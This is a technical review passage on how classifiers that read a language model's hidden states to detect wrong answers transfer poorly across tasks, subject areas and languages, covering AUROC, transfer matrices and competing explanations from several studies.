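# Poor transfer of hidden-state error detectors across tasks and domains

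## What a hidden-state error detector is and how transfer is measured

A hidden-state error detector is a small classifier that estimates whether a language model's answer is right, using numbers the model computed while processing that answer. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the detector adds almost no computation, and it needs no search engine or second model. Developers could use it to flag doubtful answers or to have a system decline a question instead of guessing. However, a detector trained on one set of questions often does much worse on another.

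Two early studies raised hopes for a general detector. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a classifier on trivia to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. It partly transferred to arithmetic, code and story completion, though they had retrained the whole language model along with it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged, and their classifier distinguished true from false statements on topics absent from its training with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, ran broader tests with weaker results and concluded that detectors transfer only between tasks that need similar skills.

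### Hidden states, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called a hidden state. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. A 200-token answer therefore produces 5,600 hidden states, and a detector could use any of them.

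A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the text before it. The model turns the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token and uses these probabilities to generate the next token of the answer.

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything by themselves, so researchers find out what it contains by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input while the language model stays unchanged. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method and its weaknesses at a time when researchers mostly used it to look for linguistic properties. An error detector is a probe trained to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

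### Building a detector

Orgad and colleagues ask a language model questions with known answers, such as the capital of Connecticut, and let it reply in its own words. They label each reply correct or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer ("Hartford"), and they leave out refusals. Different models get different questions wrong, so each model's detector needs its own labels.

Studies differ in how they label answers as right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues mostly compare texts using fixed rules, while Azizian and colleagues ask another language model to judge. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, use loose string matching, which counts a request for clarification as a wrong answer. Their models asked for clarification far more often on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, than on the trivia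 questions used for training. Some of the drop in performance between those two datasets may therefore come from the labels rather than the detector.

The next step is to choose one hidden state per answer, which means choosing a layer and a token. The choice of token matters a good deal. Orgad and colleagues tested probes on Mistral-7b-instruct's answers to TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, using a scale (explained below) that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect. A probe on the last token of the reply scored 0.71, while one on the token that completes the answer itself, "Hartford" in the example, scored 0.85. A probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76. Much of what a detector picks up must therefore concern the question rather than the particular answer.

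What remains is to fit the probe. Let $h_i$ be the saved hidden state for answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the answer was correct and $-1$ if it was wrong. Logistic regression, the usual choice, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. With the weights collected in a vector $\theta$, the score of answer $i$ is $s_i = \theta^\top h_i + b$, and $1/(1+e^{-s_i})$ converts it into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. Azizian and colleagues choose $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights:

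$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\bigl(1+\exp(-y_i s_i)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

A correct answer with a score of 3 adds only 0.05 to the sum, while a wrong answer with the same score adds 3.05. A score of 0 adds 0.69 in either case. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the loss and have the most influence on the fit. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, which matters because 3,584 free weights can easily fit chance patterns in a few thousand examples. The fitted vector $\theta$ is the correctness direction, and hidden states further along it get higher scores.

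The main alternative skips the fitting. It averages the hidden states of the correct answers, averages those of the wrong answers, and takes the difference as the direction:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call the difference-of-means method mass-mean probing and report that it identifies directions for true and false statements better than other linear probes do. It differs from logistic regression in how it treats numbers that vary together. Suppose one number in the hidden state tends to be higher for correct answers but is noisy, and another has the same average for correct and incorrect answers but shares the noise. The difference of means gives the second number no weight, while logistic regression gives it a negative weight to cancel the noise. Cancelling the noise raises the score on the training dataset,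 but it helps on other datasets only if the noise behaves the same way there.

The simpler probe could thus transfer better even where it fits the training data worse, but the evidence is mixed. When Bhandari and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the difference of means scored 0.67 and logistic regression 0.59 on Qwen2.5-3B, but on Llama-3.2-3B they scored 0.59 and 0.65. Other researchers use a support vector machine, which separates the two groups by the widest possible gap, or a small neural network, which can draw a curved boundary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) includes both alongside the two linear methods above.

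### AUROC

Most studies summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

If three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

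AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.83, even though four of them would then be below 0.4. As Kadavath and colleagues note, AUROC does not measure calibration, that is, whether answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. A good AUROC therefore does not provide a threshold for rejecting answers.

An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, so the detector has still found a pattern in the new dataset, but wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. If the correct answer scored higher in only one of six pairs, the AUROC would be 0.17, and flipping the sign of every score would raise it to 0.83. But finding out that the ranking is reversed requires labelled answers from the new dataset, which a user facing an unfamiliar task does not have.

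Orgad and colleagues report whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC. This suits their question of whether the hidden states of two tasks share any structure. But it is too generous as an estimate of practical usefulness, because no reported value can fall below 0.5 and a useless detector will score slightly above 0.5 by chance.

### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix gives the AUROC for every pair of training and test datasets. The numbers below are invented. Each of the first three rows shows the results for one detector, and the last row shows the results for a method that uses no probe.

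| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| No probe: output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The diagonal from 0.84 to 0.80 shows in-domain scores, measured on held-out examples from the training dataset. The other cells in the first three rows are transfer scores. Layouts vary between papers; Azizian and colleagues, for example, put the training tasks in the columns.

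The weakest standard for judging a cell is whether its score beats chance. The trivia detector's 0.62 on arithmetic meets this standard. The arithmetic detector's 0.38 on reading comprehension is below chance, which means the detector tends to rank correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors.

A better comparison is with the in-domain score on the target dataset, which is in the same column. The trivia detector scores 0.71 on reading comprehension, and a detector trained on reading comprehension scores 0.80, so the loss from training on the wrong task is 0.09. Along the row, the trivia detector's score falls by 0.13, from 0.84 on trivia to 0.71, but that drop also includes any difference in how hard errors are to detect in the two datasets. The in-domain score is not a strict upper limit, since it depends on how many labelled examples the target dataset had for training.

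The third reference is a score based on the model's output probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each token it produces, and a low value anywhere in the answer suggests the answer may be wrong. This score needs no training and can be used on any task if the probabilities are available, but how well it works varies greatly. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Orgad and colleagues used the lowest logit (the value before conversion to a probability) among the tokens of the answer proper. This gave an AUROC of 0.89 on mathematics, against 0.95 for a probe trained on mathematics. On Winobias, a test of who a pronoun refers to, the same method reached 0.61 and the probe 0.93. A transferred detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would therefore do worse than this untrained method on mathematics but much better on Winobias.

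In the invented matrix, the trivia detector scores 0.62 on arithmetic, below the 0.70 that output probabilities achieve. On reading comprehension it scores 0.71, which is 0.05 above the probabilities. The reading-comprehension detector scores 0.74 on trivia, but that is only 0.01 above the probabilities, a gain hardly worth having. Orgad and colleagues publish their matrix both raw and with the strongest output-based score subtracted. Subtraction can hide a probe's value, because a probe that scores the same as the output probabilities might catch different errors, and only a test of the two in combination would reveal it.

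*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) turns the same idea into a formula. It measures how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling the probe covers. The floor is the score achievable from simple inputs without the probe, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. With output probabilities as the floor and the in-domain score as a rough ceiling, the trivia detector covers (0.71 − 0.66)/(0.80 − 0.66), or about 36%, of the gap on reading comprehension.

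Garg's own experiment shows that a drop in a probe's score doesn't always mean the hidden states have failed. He trained small models to combine the results of simulated studies, then changed the data so that they contained less information about the hidden quantity the models had to infer. The probe's score, measured as the share of variation it predicted, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best achievable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the gap that the probe covered rose from 78% to 82%. Garg could calculate the best achievable score exactly because he had designed the data, which nobody can do for trivia or reading comprehension.

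### Own answers and other people's statements

Studies that seem to disagree about transfer have often trained their probes on different things. One difference is the target. An error detector predicts whether a particular model answered a question correctly, while other probes predict whether a statement is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses probes that read the final token of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The direction such a probe finds is called a truth direction. Truth labels for statements are the same for every model, unlike correctness labels, which depend on which model gave the answer.

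A truth direction does not necessarily detect a model's own errors. In Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, false statements typically replace a fact with a random alternative, such as atomic number 34 for hydrogen. The correct number appears many times in a capable model's training data, so the false statement contradicts what the model learned. When a model itself gives a wrong answer, there is often no such contradiction, because it never learned the fact or learned it incorrectly. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that statements such as one about flying zebras are unlike anything a language model would produce, so success on them may not carry over to the model's real mistakes.

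In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an error detector's signal is specific to the model that answered. They trained probes to predict one model's correctness from the hidden states of a different model that had read the same question. On the full test sets, these probes did about as well in most cases as probes on the model's own hidden states. One reason is that the models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the questions where the two models differed, probes on a model's own hidden states had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones. So a large part of a high in-domain score may reflect how hard the question is, which can be predicted equally well from another model's hidden states.

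The other difference is who wrote the text. The tested model writes self-generated answers itself, while supplied answers come from a dataset or another model and the tested model only reads them. Given the same words, the model produces the same hidden states whether it wrote them or read them, and Kadavath and colleagues remark that their models have no means of telling the two apart. However, a supplied wrong answer may be one that the model would almost never write, so a probe can learn to detect unusual text instead of errors.

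CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, tested this on summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions. They collected errors that Llama 2 13B made on its own, and created others by editing either a reference text or the source that text was supposed to follow. Probes trained on the edited examples generalised poorly to the model's own errors. The study counted a passage as an error if the source did not support it, even if the passage was true, so the result is only indirect evidence about factual questions.

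Azaria and Mitchell ran a closer but small test. They trained detectors on supplied statements and tested them on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. The layer that did best on unfamiliar topics had averaged 71% accuracy on supplied statements, but it reached only 60% on the model's own sentences, and no layer exceeded 64%. Ranking held up better than accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.76 at the best layer, so part of the loss came from the cut-off between true and false. Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figures.

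### Three explanations for poor transfer

A detector may do badly on a new task because it learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with correctness in one dataset but not in general. If a model's wrong trivia answers are longer than its right ones, a probe can score well by detecting length, but it will fail on tasks where length doesn't predict correctness. If this explanation is right, removing the shortcut from the training data should lower the in-domain score and raise the transfer score.

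Alternatively, the hidden states may hold a shared signal that the probe missed. A linear boundary may be too simple, the probe may use the wrong layer or token, or a single dataset may have too little variety to separate the general signal from patterns specific to that dataset. If so, a better probe or more varied training data should improve transfer to datasets left out of training.

Or there may be no signal shared across tasks. The model might instead compute skill-specific signals, such as one that correlates with correct recall of facts and an unrelated one that correlates with correct arithmetic. In that case, no amount of training on other tasks would produce a good detector for a new one.

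Bhandari and colleagues describe much the same three hypotheses. All three can be partly true, since a model could have a weak general signal and strong skill-specific ones, with shortcuts hiding both. A poor transfer score alone is consistent with any of them. A good score is also inconclusive, because two datasets can share a shortcut. For example, if hard questions in both tend to contain rare names, a detector that has learned to recognise them will transfer from one dataset to the other.

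## Transfer tests between trivia, arithmetic and reasoning datasets

Orgad and colleagues (October 2024, presented at ICLR 2025) and Azizian and colleagues (June 2025) tested error detectors across a wide range of tasks, using answers that the models wrote themselves. Each team trained a separate linear probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Both found that most detectors do much worse on a new task, except on questions that ask a model to recall facts.

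### Ten datasets and four models

Orgad and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Most of their datasets had 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. Mathematics had only about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing, and Winobias had about 1,500 for each.

The table gives in-domain scores for Mistral-7b-instruct. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the answer itself. The output score is the lowest logit among the answer's tokens and needs no training.

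| Dataset | What the model has to do | Probe | Output score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall facts | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | Recall several facts and combine them | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Movies | Name the actor who played a given role | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Winobias | Work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Winogrande | Work out which of two things a pronoun refers to | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
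| NLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Math | Solve arithmetic word problems | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA with context | Answer from supplied Wikipedia documents | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions with context | Answer from a supplied Wikipedia page | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| IMDB | Judge whether a film review is positive | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

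All ten probes work well on their own datasets. The output score is useful on seven datasets but close to chance on Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, the three that Orgad and colleagues class as common-sense reasoning.

Detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely outperform a score computed from the model's output logits, which requires no trained detector. Ten datasets give 90 such pairs, and most of them score above 0.5 in the raw transfer matrix for Mistral-7b-instruct. That result alone could suggest a general correctness signal, but little advantage remains after Orgad and colleagues subtract the logit-based score for each test dataset.

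Some pairs do keep an advantage, either among the fact-recall datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA without documents, and Movies) or among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI. Orgad and colleagues built Movies to test whether transfer depends on the kind of error or on the variety of the questions. Every question in Movies asks who played a certain character in a certain film, whereas TriviaQA covers many topics. The two datasets still fall in the same group, which suggests that transfer depends on the kind of error.

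Detectors trained on TriviaQA transfer to mathematics, but not the other way round, a result that fits neither group. Orgad and colleagues do not explain it, but part of the reason may be that the trivia detector had five times as many training examples. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained a classifier on trivia in 2022. According to Azizian and colleagues, it still transferred decently, though it performed worse than when trained on a mixture of tasks. However, Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole language model, so their result is weak evidence of what a probe can find in an unchanged one.

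The three other models showed similar overall patterns, but Orgad and colleagues saw enough differences to suggest that the models may encode correctness differently.

### Choices that raise the transfer scores

For each test dataset, Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on that dataset, then trained probes at this position on the other nine datasets. The choice therefore used labelled answers from the task that was meant to be unfamiliar. This probably improves transfer accuracy, although it could occasionally reduce it, since the best layer for the test dataset may be a poor one for the training dataset. The choice is mostly between layers, because the best token on nearly every dataset is the answer token or the one just after it.

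They also scored each pair by the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. Random noise raises this score very little. With 650 test questions, half of them answered correctly, a useless detector would average about 0.52, and with 10,000 questions about 0.505. Detectors that rank answers backwards gain more, since an AUROC of 0.35 becomes 0.65.

Later studies did not reverse scores below 0.5, and doing so would change some of their results. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) used probes that read Gemma-3's hidden states before the model began to answer. Probes trained on medical questions averaged 0.50 on datasets where the answer is a passage of supplied text, with scores from 0.36 on SearchQA to 0.58 on HotpotQA. Under the scoring of Orgad and colleagues, the SearchQA score would become 0.64, the highest instead of the lowest. In *The Confidence Manifold*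 (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on the hallucination dataset HaluEval, depending on the model. Reversing them would give 0.53 to 0.82. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the poor transfer was not due to a lack of signal in the hidden states.

These choices strengthen the evidence for the negative finding, because the transferred detectors rarely beat the output score even with advantages they would not have in practice. The same advantages weaken the evidence that detectors transfer within a group, particularly for common-sense reasoning.

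Orgad and colleagues subtracted the AUROC of the output score that was strongest overall, the lowest logit in the answer itself, but this was a poor baseline for the common-sense datasets. On Winogrande its AUROC was 0.48, while the lowest logit over the whole response reached 0.61. On NLI its AUROC was 0.54, while the average logit over the whole response reached 0.64. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.60 on Winogrande would thus appear to add 0.12, even though another untrained score does slightly better. Picking the best output score for each test dataset requires labels from that dataset, but so did picking the probe's layer and token.

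On NLI, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.02 for the base version of Mistral 7B. Reversing that score would separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly, better than any of the probes. The average logit over the same tokens had an AUROC of 0.93. Unless the table contains a mistake, right and wrong answers to this task must differ in some simple way, perhaps in which of the three possible labels the model gave. A detector could do well on NLI by recognising that difference, without any signal of common-sense reasoning.

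### Equal scores and equal information

Orgad and colleagues infer from the subtraction that apparent transfer reflects information already available in the logits. This is plausible because a probe on a late layer has access to whatever determines the output probabilities, but equal scores do not prove it.

Suppose a transferred probe and the output score both reach an AUROC of 0.75 on some dataset. If the probe only measures the model's confidence, combining the two scores leaves the AUROC at 0.75. If each score follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and their errors are independent, the best combination reaches 0.83. The subtracted matrix would contain a zero in both cases.

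The most direct experiment is to fit a logistic regression on some labelled answers from the test dataset, using only the output score and the transferred probe's score as inputs, and measure the AUROC on the remaining answers. An improvement over the output score alone would mean the probe had added useful information. This experiment is meant to test what information the probe's score carries. It would not make the detector ready for use on unfamiliar tasks, because the fit needs labels.

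Another method is to compare only answers with nearly the same output score. Among these answers, the score barely separates right from wrong, so if the transferred probe still ranks the right answers higher, it must be using other information. One could also match the training data by pairing right and wrong trivia answers with equal output scores, so that confidence no longer predicts correctness. If a probe trained on these pairs fails on mathematics, the original transfer probably came from confidence.

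Some evidence suggests that confidence transfers better than a probe. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) compares a hidden-state probe with SCAO, a confidence-based method. The probe did better within a dataset, while SCAO did better on unfamiliar ones. The paper suggests this is because SCAO reduces the last hidden state to a single number, its distance from the vectors that represent words in the model's vocabulary. This discards much of what a probe could learn, including patterns that hold only in the training dataset. The explanation has not been tested directly, but it fits the subtracted matrix, in which detectors with thousands of weights have difficulty outperforming a single number.

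### Seven datasets and three models

Azizian and colleagues fixed the layers and tokens in advance and did not subtract an output score's AUROC from the probe's, which makes their results easier to interpret than those of Orgad and colleagues. They used the last layer and the one at 75% of the model's depth, with the token that ends the answer and the one before it, and all four combinations gave similar results. They averaged AUROCs over five runs and compared each transferred probe with one trained on the test dataset. Their matrix therefore measures how much performance a detector loses when it is trained on a different task. The matrix of Orgad and colleagues measures whether a trained detector outperforms the output score.

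The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all tuned to follow instructions. The datasets were:

- TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which cover general knowledge
- SQuAD, which asks about a supplied passage
- BioASQ, which consists of biology questions
- SVAMP, with simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K, with harder mathematical word problems

Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but BioASQ and the mathematics datasets stayed isolated. Azizian and colleagues put SQuAD in neither category. For most pairs of datasets, the transferred probe performed much worse than one trained on the test dataset. The team also found that the probes' directions had little in common and that training on mixtures of tasks did not remove the problem.

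The agreement between the studies is stronger evidence because their methods differed. They had only two datasets in common, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and they used different models and labelled answers differently. In the later study, Azizian and colleagues probed the end of the reply, which Orgad and colleagues had found to be a worse place to probe than the answer itself, so they may have missed part of the signal. But Orgad and colleagues also found poor transfer when they probed the answer itself, so probe position is unlikely to explain the whole result.

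The task categories do not separate skills cleanly. Azizian and colleagues call TriviaQA a fact-recall task in their discussion of the results, but their dataset list describes it as reading comprehension with a supplied text. If the models did see such a text, the fact-recall group includes a task that needs a different skill. In the study by Orgad and colleagues, the models answered TriviaQA from memory. Conversely, BioASQ fell outside the fact-recall group, although answering a biology question usually involves recalling facts too.

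### The case for skill-specific signals

From their results, Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models have many skill-specific mechanisms for encoding truthfulness and no universal one. The argument has four premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. A probe trained on a dataset can tell right from wrong answers in that dataset, so the hidden states contain a correctness signal for it.
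2. A probe trained on one dataset rarely beats the output probabilities on another.
3. The exceptions are mostly pairs of datasets that need similar skills.
4. If the model had one general correctness signal, a probe trained on any of the datasets would learn it and would beat the output probabilities on the others.

It would follow that the model has no general signal and has separate ones for separate skills.

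The first premise is well supported. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average scores of 0.39 to 0.66 across three other question sets, depending on the model, while probes trained on those sets scored 0.61 to 0.96. The second premise is also well supported for the models that Orgad and colleagues tested.

The third is true as a description, but datasets that test similar skills often also share a question format. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA all consist of short factual questions, and Winobias and Winogrande both ask about pronouns with two candidates. Separating skill from format requires varying one while holding the other fixed. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) varied the format by applying detectors trained on plain arithmetic questions, without further training, to arithmetic inside structured step-by-step solutions.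 Accuracy was around 85%, nearly the same as for detectors trained on such solutions. This favours the skill-specific account, since it shows that a detector can stay accurate when only the format changes.

Other results fit this account less well. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict the outcome when a model verifies its own answer, which is related to correctness but distinct from it. Probes trained on MNLI, the dataset behind the NLI task above, scored 0.93 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.99 for probes trained on TriviaQA itself. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored 0.59 on MNLI, compared with 0.87 for probes trained on MNLI. Orgad and colleagues put these two tasks in different skill groups, so the account predicts poor transfer in both directions.

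Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model on the same three datasets. Llama's probes beat the accuracy of always guessing the more common label by an average of 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and 15.2 on the other datasets. Gemma's and Qwen's transferred probes did worse on average than this baseline. Accuracy exaggerates such failures, because a probe can rank answers well and still have its threshold in the wrong place for a new dataset. But the datasets require the same skills from all three models, so the skills required cannot be the only factor in transfer. The paper points out that Llama 3's developers describe a training stage for factuality and refusals, and that the reports on the other two models do not.

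The fourth premise of the argument needs the most support. A probe learns whatever best separates right from wrong answers in its training data, and that signal may not work on other data.

Suppose that two numbers in the hidden state matter, each with independent noise and a standard deviation of 1. The first is a general signal. On both trivia and arithmetic, its average is 1 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The second number is 2 higher for right answers on arithmetic but 0.5 lower for right answers on trivia. With plenty of data, the probes will weight the two numbers in proportion to these differences:

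$$\theta_{\text{arithmetic}} \propto (1,\ 2), \qquad \theta_{\text{trivia}} \propto (1,\ -0.5)$$

If the noise follows a bell curve, the arithmetic probe has an in-domain AUROC of 0.94 and the trivia probe 0.79. Each scores exactly 0.50 on the other dataset because the two correctness directions are at right angles. For the arithmetic probe on trivia, the general signal contributes $1 \times 1 = 1$ and the second number contributes $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$, which cancel. A detector that used only the first number would score 0.76 on both datasets, so chance-level transfer between two probes doesn't show that their datasets share no correctness signal.

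Transfer becomes one-way if the second number is unrelated to correctness on trivia. The trivia probe then uses only the general signal and scores 0.76 on arithmetic. The arithmetic probe still gives most of its weight to the second number, which is noise on trivia, and scores 0.62 there. Orgad and colleagues found this pattern between TriviaQA and mathematics. The example does not show that their models work this way, but a shared signal combined with a stronger task-specific one would explain the one-way transfer, which entirely separate mechanisms do not.

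*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) draws the same inference from a single pair of tasks. Detectors trained on competition mathematics scored 0.54 and 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, while detectors trained on ARC-Challenge itself scored 0.63 to 0.69. The paper interprets this as a sign that error signals occupy different directions in different domains. The detectors may well have learned different directions, but the model could still have one that is shared across domains.

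Experiments with real models support this objection. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on some kinds of deceptive statement failed on ordinary true and false statements, with one scoring about 0.28. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one of them, and the paper states that low transfer does not rule out a general direction. The pooled result is limited evidence for such a direction, because the probe has seen every task and may have combined several separate signals. It does show that a direction can exist that none of the separately trained probes would reveal.

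A probe may also transfer poorly because it is too simple. Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma-2-2b-it's hidden states on TriviaQA from 2,304 numbers each to a smaller set that kept the main patterns of variation, then trained small neural networks on the result. A few dozen numbers preserved most of the in-domain signal. Transfer to PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, held up with 256 numbers, dropped sharply below that, and disappeared with 16 or fewer. Transfer can therefore depend on information spread over parts of the hidden state that contribute little to the in-domain score. However, Azizian and colleagues found that non-linear probes trained on several tasks at once transferred no better than linear ones.

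The fourth premise also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a general signal would let a probe beat the output probabilities. If the model used a general estimate of its own correctness when choosing each word, the output probabilities would reflect that estimate, and a probe that found it would score about the same as they do. The subtraction would then remove the signal under study. For Mistral-7b-instruct, one fixed rule, the lowest logit in the answer, scores between 0.67 and 0.87 on seven datasets that include trivia, arithmetic, reading comprehension and film reviews. This correctness signal works across different skills, though it fails on the three common-sense datasets.

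## Transfer tests across subject areas, languages, documents and long reasoning

Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. tested detectors mainly on short English answers. Other researchers have tested them on law, finance, code, Arabic text, answers drawn from a supplied document, and the long reasoning that newer models write before they answer. Detectors usually do worse after any of these changes, but the loss ranges from almost none to all of their ability to detect errors.

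### Six subject areas and a few dozen neurons

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six subject areas. It counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so its classifiers are error detectors. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models. The last column is the average for detectors trained on the other five subjects.

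| Subject | Dataset and task | Answer format | In-domain | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | TriviaQA: recall facts | Free text | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Law | CaseHOLD: identify what a court held | Five choices | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Finance | FinancialPhraseBank: classify the sentiment of a sentence | Three labels | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Science | ARC-Challenge: answer school science questions | Four choices | 0.80 | 0.59 |
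| Morality | ETHICS: judge everyday conduct | Two labels | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Code | Devign: decide whether code has a security flaw | Two labels | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The detectors averaged 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. The gap ranged from 0.160 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 for Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear trend by model size. Weak results on code do not explain the gap, since the averages without code are 0.82 and 0.59.

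These detectors use the activations of individual neurons instead of a whole hidden state. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, and each neuron in that network computes one number, its activation, from the incoming hidden state. The network multiplies the activation by that neuron's fixed vector and adds the result to the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, while its hidden state at each layer has 4,096 numbers.

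Vaddi and Vaddi follow a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2025. For neuron $j$, with activation $a_j$ and fixed vector $w_j$, they calculate the size of its contribution:

$$c_j = a_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert$$

They then fit a logistic regression to all these values, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, $\sum_j|\theta_j|$. This penalty pushes weights of every size toward zero equally strongly, so most of them end at exactly zero. The squared penalty that Azizian and colleagues used also shrinks weights, but rarely to exactly zero, because it hardly affects weights that are already small. The neurons with nonzero weights are the "hallucination neurons". On trivia, Phi-3.5-mini had 71 of them and Nemotron-Mini-4B had 131.

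A probe on a hidden state can pick up a signal that thousands of neurons produce together. The neuron detector covers every layer but uses only a small selection of neurons, and that selection is partly arbitrary. If two neurons carry nearly the same information in the training data, the sparsity penalty may keep either one. When Vaddi and Vaddi refitted their detectors with different random seeds, two fits shared on average 47% of the neurons that at least one of them had selected. If a fit keeps a neuron that tracks correctness only in legal questions and drops a near-duplicate that tracks it in every subject, the detector will fail on science even though the model has a shared signal. The experiment therefore shows that sparse detectors transfer poorly, but it doesn't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that different subjects involve different populations of neurons.

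The averages are more reliable than the individual results, because the test sets had only 26 to 264 answers each. For example, Llama's in-domain score on finance is 0.890 in the transfer matrix but 0.662 in the paper's robustness analysis. The average over all models and subjects is 0.793 in that analysis, close to the original 0.783.

Some detectors ranked answers backwards on a new subject. Phi-3.5-mini's legal detector scored 0.256 on 192 moral judgements, and Nemotron's code detector scored 0.210 on 66. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons can signal an error in one subject and a correct answer in another. A simpler possibility is that a detector has learned which label the model gave. For example, if a model calls too much code vulnerable, most of its "yes" answers on code will be wrong, and a detector trained on them may learn to treat "yes" as a sign of error. If the model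 is too reluctant to say "yes" on moral questions, its "yes" answers will mostly be right, and the detector will rank them backwards.

The best transfer in the study was between law and science. Legal detectors averaged 0.70 on science, and science detectors averaged 0.72 on law. In Mistral 7B, these scores were 0.87 and 0.85, close to the in-domain scores of 0.93 and 0.86. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this transfer to the structured reasoning that both subjects require, but answer format could also explain it, because law and science were the only two subjects with multiple-choice questions.

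Switching the neurons off or amplifying them in three models changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The neurons therefore seem to mark errors rather than cause them, and a marker can stop being useful on a new subject even if the errors still arise in the same way.

### English and Arabic

Because each subject in that study had a single dataset, changing the subject also changed the dataset. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) avoided this problem for language by translating 772 TruthfulQA questions into Arabic. It also used HalluScore, a separate set of 827 Arabic questions covering Arab culture, religion, mathematical reasoning and common misconceptions, so it could change the language, the dataset or both.

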